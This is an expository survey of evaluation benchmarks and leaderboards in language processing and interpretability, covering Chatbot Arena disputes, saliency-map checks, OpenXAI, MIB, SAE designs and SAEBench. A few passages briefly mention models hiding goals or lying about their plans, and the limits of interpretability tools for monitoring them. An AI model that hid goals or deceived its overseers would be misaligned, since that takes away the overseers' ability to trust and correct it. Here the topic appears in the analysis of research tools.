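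Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that researchers built more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and keeps 97% of its performance. Practical demand can evidently direct research without a ranking. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think there would be more such work if leaderboards required teams to report their models' efficiency, and they suggest letting users rerank the models by their own priorities.

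Bowman and Dahl answer critics who wanted to replace ordinary test sets with adversarial ones. To make an adversarial test, people write questions and keep those that a current model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can then score higher by making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose two models each fail 10 questions in 100, with no failures in common. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally accurate on the original 100.

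Bowman and Dahl (2021) would rather repair benchmarks than abandon them. They propose four requirements: a benchmark should test the full range of skills a task involves, have reliable labels, be large enough to detect small improvements, and discourage biased models. Making a benchmark large enough is expensive. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and they estimate that half a million examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. Covering the full range of skills is even harder, because nobody can prove that a dataset tests the ability it is supposed to test.

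HANS supports their case in one respect, because McCoy and colleagues found a specific gap in MNLI's data and filling it helped. But this kind of repair requires agreement on the right answers. Linguists can reach it for sentences about doctors and actors, while interpretability researchers usually have no agreed answers about what happens inside a large model.

### Chatbot Arena

Fixed questions with fixed answers became less useful once people started using language models for open-ended conversation. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, has no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. From the votes, the site estimates a strength $\pi_i$ for each model so that

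$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

A model with twice its opponent's strength should win two-thirds of the votes. The site converts these strengths into scores, and the models discussed here score a little over 1,000 points.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the ranking with data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, a company that competes in the ranking. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the version they chose. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, a provider that tested 27 versions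 then made public a model that took second place. Sadeghi and colleagues add that Meta's leaderboard entry was an experimental version tuned for chat and differed substantially from the model it released.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the models are identical, because every score includes some luck. If 27 identical models each have a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two copies of the same model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

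LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly points out that the two copies' scores lie within each other's margins of error, but a company that publishes the higher score still benefits from luck. LMArena also denies that there was a secret policy, saying that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any developer can enter several versions if the site has capacity.

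The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulations, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these gains just reflect how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena's estimate seems better supported for the gain from luck alone, but even 11 points could matter on a leaderboard where four models are within 17 points of each other.

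The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies on social media ignored the problem of companies testing dozens of models and publishing only the best result. In its longer response, LMArena promised a partial remedy. If a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

Collecting new votes corrects for lucky scores, but not for models that developers have adapted to the tastes of Arena's visitors. LMArena considers it good if testing helps companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that the visitors' favorite may not be the best model for anyone else. They trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared each with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data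 won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the second copy scored slightly lower than the first, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

LMArena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decides the winner on ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation could weaken once developers train on Arena-style prompts. The experiment shows that a model can improve a lot on Arena-style prompts without improving on a broader exam, but not how much any company's actual rank depended on such gains.

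Access to the data matters for the same reason, since companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. They count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding these brings the open total to 38.6%, close to the 40.9% that LMArena gives for open models.

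### Using rankings without trusting them

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. All eight expressed doubts about leaderboards, and seven knew that companies can tailor models to fixed benchmarks. Yet Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight used rankings as a rough guide. One described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a way to decide which models to try first.

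Leaderboards influenced the eight participants' choice of model less than colleagues did. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena's, to fixed benchmarks, partly because they found votes easier to interpret than a percentage on an unfamiliar exam. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what models cost to use, much as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proposed six years earlier.

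The "paradox" that people use leaderboards despite distrusting them may come partly from the interviews. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about language model leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed participants examples. Those five could give an opinion about leaderboards but are unlikely to have relied on them.

The differences between fields are more informative, because they concern the participants' own experience of getting published. The systems and privacy researchers said that their fields judge work on theoretical guarantees, such as formal proofs. In human–computer interaction, one participant said, reviewers accept that a paper's models may no longer be the newest. Reviewers in language processing do expect comparisons with the state of the art, so researchers who are skeptical of a leaderboard still have little freedom to ignore it. One participant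 said that reviewers sometimes asked why a paper had not used a larger model, even though an academic budget could not pay for one.

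## Scoring explanations against a known answer: OpenXAI and MIB

A saliency map shows which parts of an input influenced a model's prediction. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the map is a second image in which the most influential pixels are brightest. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $S(x)$ is the network's score for the label and $E(x)$ is the rate at which that score changes as each pixel changes. Gradient maps are noisy, so researchers proposed many alternatives, often guided by how convincing the pictures looked. They had no answer key, because nobody knows the correct map for a network trained on photographs.

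### A check that some maps failed

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the maps without an answer key. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and compared the maps with those of a normally trained network.

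Gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network. Guided backpropagation builds on the method Zeiler and Fergus used to find faults in AlexNet, and Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that both methods partly reconstruct the input picture. Zeiler and Fergus's repairs still lowered AlexNet's error, so a method with this weakness can be useful for some purposes.

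Multiplying the gradient by each pixel's value produced a map in which the bird stayed visible after several layers had become random. The map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the label, but someone judging by eye could mistake such a map for a real explanation.

Passing this test doesn't show that a map is right, and failing it may be weaker evidence against a map than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation's maps did this and looked different from those of a random network, so the method passed the modified test.

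### OpenXAI's leaderboards

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) gathered many such tests into one framework with public leaderboards. Each input is a table row of facts about, for example, a loan applicant or a patient, and an explanation gives every column an importance score.

The answer key for such data is easy to get wrong. Suppose the correct label depends only on columns A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A network could learn to use C and D and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly named C and D would lose marks, because the key describes the data and not the network. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by generating artificial data with independent columns. They also tested the methods on logistic regression, a model simple enough that its weights can serve as the key.

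Six of OpenXAI's metrics compare an explanation $E$ with the key $G$. The most basic is feature agreement,

$$\text{FA} = \frac{|T_k(E) \cap T_k(G)|}{k},$$

where $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ most important columns. Stricter versions also require the same order, or agreement on whether a column raised or lowered the prediction. Where there is no key, OpenXAI alters the columns that an explanation ranks highest, which turns the input $x$ into $x'$, and measures the average change in the model's predicted probability $f$:

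$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(x')|.$$

A large gap suggests that the model uses those columns. Three more metrics measure stability, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

The table gives some results for logistic regression. The scores for feature agreement and the prediction gap come from a dataset about adults' incomes. The instability scores come from the artificial data and are on a logarithmic scale.

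| Method | What a column's score means | Feature agreement (higher is better) | Prediction gap (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change | 0.999 | 0.124 | 2.49 |
| Integrated gradients | Average effect on the way from a blank input | 1.000 | 0.124 | 1.17 |
| SmoothGrad | Average effect over noisy copies | 0.999 | 0.124 | 9.69 |
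| LIME | Weight in a simple model fitted near the input | 0.924 | 0.126 | 9.10 |
| SHAP | Share of the credit for the prediction | 0.363 | 0.062 | 9.35 |
| Gradient × input | Effect times the column's value | 0.359 | 0.062 | 2.50 |
| Random | Nothing | 0.188 | 0.043 | 11.58 |

LIME has the largest prediction gap but matches the key less well than the gradient does. SmoothGrad matches the key almost perfectly but is nearly as unstable as random scores. A researcher could therefore call either integrated gradients or LIME the state of the art, depending on the metric. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to find out which methods are reliable in which respects, so these disagreements are results for them, but a bank still wouldn't know which method to use.

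SHAP's low agreement also reflects the choice of answer key. In a model that computes $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the weights make $x_1$ more important, because a small change in it has four times the effect of the same change in $x_2$. But for a person with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 4$, $x_2$ contributes 2 to the result and $x_1$ only 0.2. If the weights are the key, a method that reports contributions is marked wrong in this case, even if the person asked about contributions, which is also a reasonable question.

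### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers who study circuits need known answers for models more complicated than logistic regression. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models. Each step of the program has a known place in the network, so researchers can check which parts a method finds and which it misses.

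Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. The networks in InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, are trained, but the training pushes each one to carry out the steps of a chosen program in chosen components.

The main objection to both is that success on small artificial models may not carry over, as Sharkey and colleagues warn. Researchers can't be sure that a network trained in the usual way learned the algorithm they expected, and a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble anything that ordinary training produces. Models trained to hide a goal raise similar doubts.

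### MIB: finding circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which relies mostly on ordinary language models. They complained that researchers usually compared their new methods with older ones on tests they had designed themselves. MIB has two leaderboards, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model represents a particular concept. Entrants submit their results for scoring on test data they can't see.

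The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama with 8 billion. There are four main tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Arithmetic:** add or subtract numbers of up to two digits.
- **Multiple choice:** pick the color of an object when the prompt has already given it.
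- **ARC:** answer grade-school science questions.

Interpretability researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic extensively. Mueller and colleagues added multiple choice and ARC to MIB because few had worked on them, and they warned that repeatedly studying the same tasks can produce progress that applies only to those tasks.

Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so MIB tests whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Everything outside the circuit gets its activations from an altered prompt, such as one with different names, which pushes the model towards a different answer. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

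$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every component gets the altered activations. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points, the fully altered model prefers the other name by 4, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 2, then $f = (2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$.

A larger circuit usually reproduces more of the behavior, so a method could raise its score by including more of the model. MIB therefore asks for circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the fraction of the model's connections included, and combines their results into two scores:

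$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. The two can conflict, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. On IOI in Google's Gemma 2, one leading method had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different circuits, since faithfulness can't average 3.20 and also stay within 0.04 of 1 on average. For a safety question, CMD seems better, and Mueller and colleagues recommend it for explaining a model's full algorithm, including when the behavior is undesirable.

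The most direct way to find a circuit is to patch every connection in turn, but this takes too long on a large model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. These estimates are rough, and integrated gradients improves them by averaging several gradients. Information flow routes uses no patches and identifies components whose output closely resembles the input of a later component.

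MIB also includes one InterpBench-style network, trained to do IOI with a known circuit. A method's score on that network is the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so 1 is best. The other columns give the CMD on IOI in ordinary models.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
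| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients on inputs did best on average over all the tasks. The results also give some support to the objection to testing on networks with a known mechanism. Information flow routes matched integrated gradients on inputs when the circuit was known, but did much worse on ordinary models, and worse than random on Gemma and Llama. Exact patching did worse than random on the known circuit and best of all on GPT-2 Small, though Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. This comparison includes only one artificial network, and it scores that network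 on recovering the right connections but the ordinary models on reproducing behavior.

Some methods scored higher on MIB because they resembled its evaluation. Circuits found by substituting activations from altered prompts scored better than those found by substituting average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since MIB's evaluation also uses altered prompts.

### MIB: finding concepts

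MIB's other leaderboard, for "causal variables", starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. The entrant has to find where the model stores whether there is a carry.

To check an answer, MIB runs the model on $17 + 25$, which needs a carry, and on $30 + 47$, which doesn't. It then copies only the proposed carry features from the $30 + 47$ run into the $17 + 25$ run. If they really represent the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect,

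$$\text{Faith} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\left[H_{X \leftarrow c}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of prompt pairs. $H_{X \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts for prompt $b$ when the variable $X$ takes its value from prompt $c$, and $N_{\Pi \leftarrow c}(b)$ is the model's answer when the features $\Pi$ do. The brackets equal 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. IOI uses a different measure of error.

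Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions by training on this score. The other methods start from existing units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and learn only which of them to swap. In MIB, "plain neurons" are the individual numbers in any list of activations. The scores below are percentages, averaged over the model's layers. The city task comes from an earlier benchmark, RAVEL.

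| Units | Answer to a color question (Gemma) | Position of the answer in ARC (Gemma) | A city's continent (Gemma) | Carrying the one (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 95 | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Plain neurons | 84 | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE features | 73 | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| Principal components | 57 | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| All activations at once | 61 | 43 | 48 | 35 |

DAS did best almost everywhere. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, although researchers had developed SAEs because they thought neurons were hard to interpret. On this evidence, anyone who needs to find a known concept in a model has little reason to train an SAE first.

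The comparison with DAS is weaker evidence against SAEs as tools for discovery. DAS requires researchers to specify the concept to look for, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that learn their features without such help. An SAE might find a concept that nobody had thought of, but this wouldn't improve its MIB score, because every entry starts from a hypothesis that the benchmark's creators wrote down. The comparison with plain neurons is fairer, since researchers selected neurons and SAE features in the same way.

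Low scores are harder to interpret. On Gemma, every method did about as well as chance at finding the carry, which could mean either that the methods failed or that Gemma doesn't carry the one. MIB scores can't distinguish these explanations, because a method that correctly found no carry would score as low as one that missed it. The second explanation is plausible, since Mueller and colleagues cite a paper by Yaniv Nikankin and others arguing that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm.

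### Ranking methods regardless of their use

Mueller and colleagues call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". They want MIB to establish which methods are best in general, "regardless of downstream application". They argue that many approaches to AI safety need to locate something inside a model at some stage, so better methods for locating things would help all of them. ImageNet offers a precedent, because networks that ranked higher on it usually did better on other image collections.

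The same might hold for MIB, but its tasks cannot show this, because none of them concerns deception, hidden goals or any other safety problem. The tasks are also more convenient than a safety investigation would be, because each has a short correct answer and MIB's creators could write altered prompts with known answers. It is hard to say what the altered prompt should be for a model that might be lying about its plans. The tests for causal variables use only examples that the model gets right, whereas a safety researcher often wants to know why a model went wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest explaining failures as a possible extension.

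Even on MIB's own tasks, a method's rank depends partly on its purpose. Researchers have to choose between the CPR and CMD metrics based on whether they want to find what helps a model do something or explain everything that affects its behavior. More than a year after MIB appeared, Barez and colleagues still listed evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### The 2025 shared task

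BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods, eight for circuits and two for causal variables. Eight of the nine researchers behind one circuit entry also worked on the causal variable entry, and another circuit team included two of the competition's organizers.

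The entries mostly refined existing methods. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from four existing ways of scoring connections. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on different samples of the data and discarded connections that sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. They also improved how a circuit is built from the scores. Nicolò Brunello and colleagues departed furthest from existing methods, tracing whole paths through the model instead of single connections. Their method did well on IOI in GPT-2 Small, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly in Qwen, at 0.57.

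Mondorf and colleagues raised the best CPR on IOI from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 Small and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. Many of the improvements in CMD, where lower is better, were only 0.01. On multiple choice in Llama, Nikankin and colleagues had a worse CMD than attribution patching, 0.45 compared with 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner.

Lea Hirlimann's team, the only one to enter the causal variable track, made the largest gains by adding nonlinear steps to DAS, which let the method combine activations in more complicated ways. On Llama, a simple version raised the score for a city's continent from 75% to 84% and for its country from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues cite work showing that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find almost any concept, including one that the model doesn't have. A higher score might then reflect what the method learned rather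 than what the model represents, a case of Goodhart's law. Hirlimann's team used the most complex step only in training, and the simple version did about as well, but Arad and colleagues still call for more checks.

None of the entries raised a new question about what models do, partly because the organizers of a shared task choose the questions to make the methods comparable. The competition also did little for the neglected tasks that MIB was meant to promote. Only one team submitted circuits for the science questions, and only for Gemma on the easier set. Nobody tried these questions in the causal variable track. The organizers suggest that limited computing power may explain some of the gaps. Mueller and colleagues had written that beating the baselines on the carry would require "genuine progress", and the simple version of Hirlimann's method scored 53% there on Llama, compared with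 54% for ordinary DAS.

Only four teams took part in the competition, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. It was too small to have drawn many people away from other questions.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on individual neurons. The reasons they give suggest that the MIB leaderboard did not prompt this change in direction, even though MIB had found in 2025 that SAE features were no better than neurons.

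In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that re-examined the evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and many researchers took this as evidence of superposition. The essay reports that no later part of the network recovered the car information from those neurons. Cammarata also retrained the same vision network with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version.

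For one language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He warns against optimizing this figure directly, because it depends on what counts as one job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

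Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to answer three older objections to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published that November. One objection was that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. They looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, they tested neurons on safety problems. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

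The question is not settled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number for each piece of text. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per text as the smallest.

This work appears to have arisen largely independently of MIB's result. Cammarata started from a vision circuit found years before MIB existed, and Shone and Dunlap started from objections in the earlier literature. Goodfire and Anthropic also use "neuron" to mean a unit inside each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), whereas MIB's neurons include the numbers passed between layers. MIB's finding therefore provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons are interpretable.

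The work of Tigges and colleagues has one indirect link to MIB. It builds on earlier studies of neurons, including work by Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features. They drew on MIB, among other work, for how to evaluate a circuit, but used it to study a question that MIB's leaderboards don't cover.

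## Sparse autoencoders: competing on reconstruction scores, then on SAEBench

Researchers spent much of 2024 comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one another, before MIB compared them with other methods. They had no known set of correct features to check against, so they measured how accurately each new design reconstructed a model's activations and how few features it needed to do so.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

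An SAE takes a list of activations $x$ from a language model, converts it into feature strengths $h$, and uses those to build a copy $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

Training sets $W_E$, $W_D$, $b_E$ and $b_D$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which switches those features off. The features, often tens of thousands of them, far outnumber the activations. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature, so the copy is essentially a weighted sum of the active features' directions.

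In the original design, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. When $\lambda$ is small, the reconstruction is accurate but uses too many features for a person to read. Increasing $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

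Papers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of active features. One common measure of accuracy is the loss recovered. Researchers put the copy into the language model in place of the real activations and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting text:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the copy, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers 7.6 of a possible 8, or 95%. Researchers train SAEs at several levels of sparsity and plot accuracy against L0, and a new design counts as an improvement if its curve is higher.

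### Three designs in four months

The penalty on feature strength has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose an SAE has one feature, whose correct strength is 1, and $\lambda = 1$. Training then minimizes $(1-h)^2 + h$, where $h$ is the strength the SAE assigns to the feature. The minimum is at $h = 0.5$, half the correct strength, even though a perfect copy was possible.

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by using one part of the SAE to select which features are active and another to estimate their strength, with the sparsity penalty applied only to the first. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as the original design to reconstruct activations comparably well.

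OpenAI researchers removed the penalty in June 2024. Their TopK SAE, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the others to zero, so researchers can choose L0 directly. Its curve was better than the original design's and about as good as the Gated SAE's. The largest TopK SAE had 16 million features and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

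In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, claimed the state of the art for a third design. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold $\theta$ for each feature and ignores anything below it:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations consistently better than Gated SAEs, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs.

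The features did not become noticeably easier to understand. For *Jumping Ahead*, five people rated 405 features from 81 SAEs without knowing which design each came from, and the three designs got similar ratings. An automated test found a small improvement. An earlier blind study of Gated SAEs also did not establish whether their features were clearer than the original design's. These studies were too small to rule out modest gains, but they suggest that a better curve did not bring a comparable gain in interpretability.

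The researchers knew that the curve was an imperfect guide. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" and wrote that principled evaluation of SAEs was still at an early stage. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, without explaining anything.

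They also showed that the loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, but when its copy of GPT-4's activations replaced the originals, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The score is measured against replacing the activations with zeros, which damages a model so badly that even a poor copy recovers most of the loss.

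### DeepMind's retrospective

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's SAE work as involving "significant tactical errors". The team thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had tested SAEs on concrete tasks instead of comparing their reconstruction curves.

The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into something a person could read, but it could not tell from improvements in the curve whether this was possible. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent evidence, but the team considered it unrealistic and had no way to interpret a smaller but nonzero error. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what an SAE with a given error could be used for.

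Suppose one SAE recovers 95% of the loss and another 97%. Both may be good enough if the missing part is noise, but neither is good enough if it includes the concept an investigator is looking for. Google DeepMind reports that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so at least some of what is missing is meaningful.

The team learned more from testing predictions about what SAEs would be good for. It had expected classifiers built from SAE features to be more accurate on unfamiliar data, but they mostly were not. SAEs were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person or place. The team decided that this did not justify the field's level of investment and gave SAE research a lower priority.

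The team made this judgement in hindsight, in an essay that argues for working on concrete tasks, and has no way to test what would have happened if it had chosen differently in 2024. But the team is criticising its own published successes, which makes the judgement more credible than a rival's complaint would be.

### SAEBench

By the time the team published this judgement, other researchers had tried to replace reconstruction scores as the way to compare SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced *SAEBench*, a benchmark with eight metrics, and used it to score more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. In a post launching the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues listed nine recent SAE variants and asked how well any of the improvements worked.

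| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well when it uses the SAE's copy? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe a feature well enough to predict when it is active? |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature, or a handful, detect a given concept, such as positive sentiment? |
| Feature absorption | Does a feature fail to respond in some cases where it should? |
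| RAVEL | Can changing some features make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing some features remove knowledge of hazardous biology and leave other knowledge intact? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | If a classifier for professions has come to rely on gender, does deleting the gender features correct it? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting the features for one category damage only the classifier for that category? |

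Feature absorption is a fault that the older measures, sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, could reward. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that represents both concepts needs two active features for a text about pigs. It can use just one by building "mammal" into the pig feature and switching the mammal feature off for pigs. This improves sparsity without making the reconstruction worse, but the mammal feature no longer activates on pigs, and its description doesn't mention the exception. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that works on 95% of them and inexplicably fails on the rest. Someone using such a feature to monitor a model would not know which cases it missed.

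Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to avoid this. During training, a small group of features has to rebuild the activations alone, then a larger group that includes it, and finally the whole dictionary. The smallest group has to cover everything with few features, which favors keeping general concepts intact.

Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on reconstruction than the leading designs, so a researcher who relied on that measure would have rejected them. When fewer than 100 features were active, they ranked fifth of the seven designs for loss recovered. But at typical levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most other designs got worse at separating concepts, while Matryoshka SAEs generally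 improved.

These results come from Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that a design's ranking depends on the model.

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the metrics into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide trade-offs. Users of the benchmark's website can compare SAEs on whichever metric matters to them. This avoids GLUE's problem of a single average that depends on which tasks it includes. However, having eight metrics, some in several versions, gives a new SAE design more chances to rank first on at least one.

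SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, but they kept those tasks for coverage. An SAE design can therefore rank first on a task where a simpler method works better.

### SAE probes and ordinary baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked whether SAEs improve on existing tools for one practical job, training probes. They collected 113 datasets, covering questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. Two of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had worked on both the Gated and JumpReLU SAE designs.

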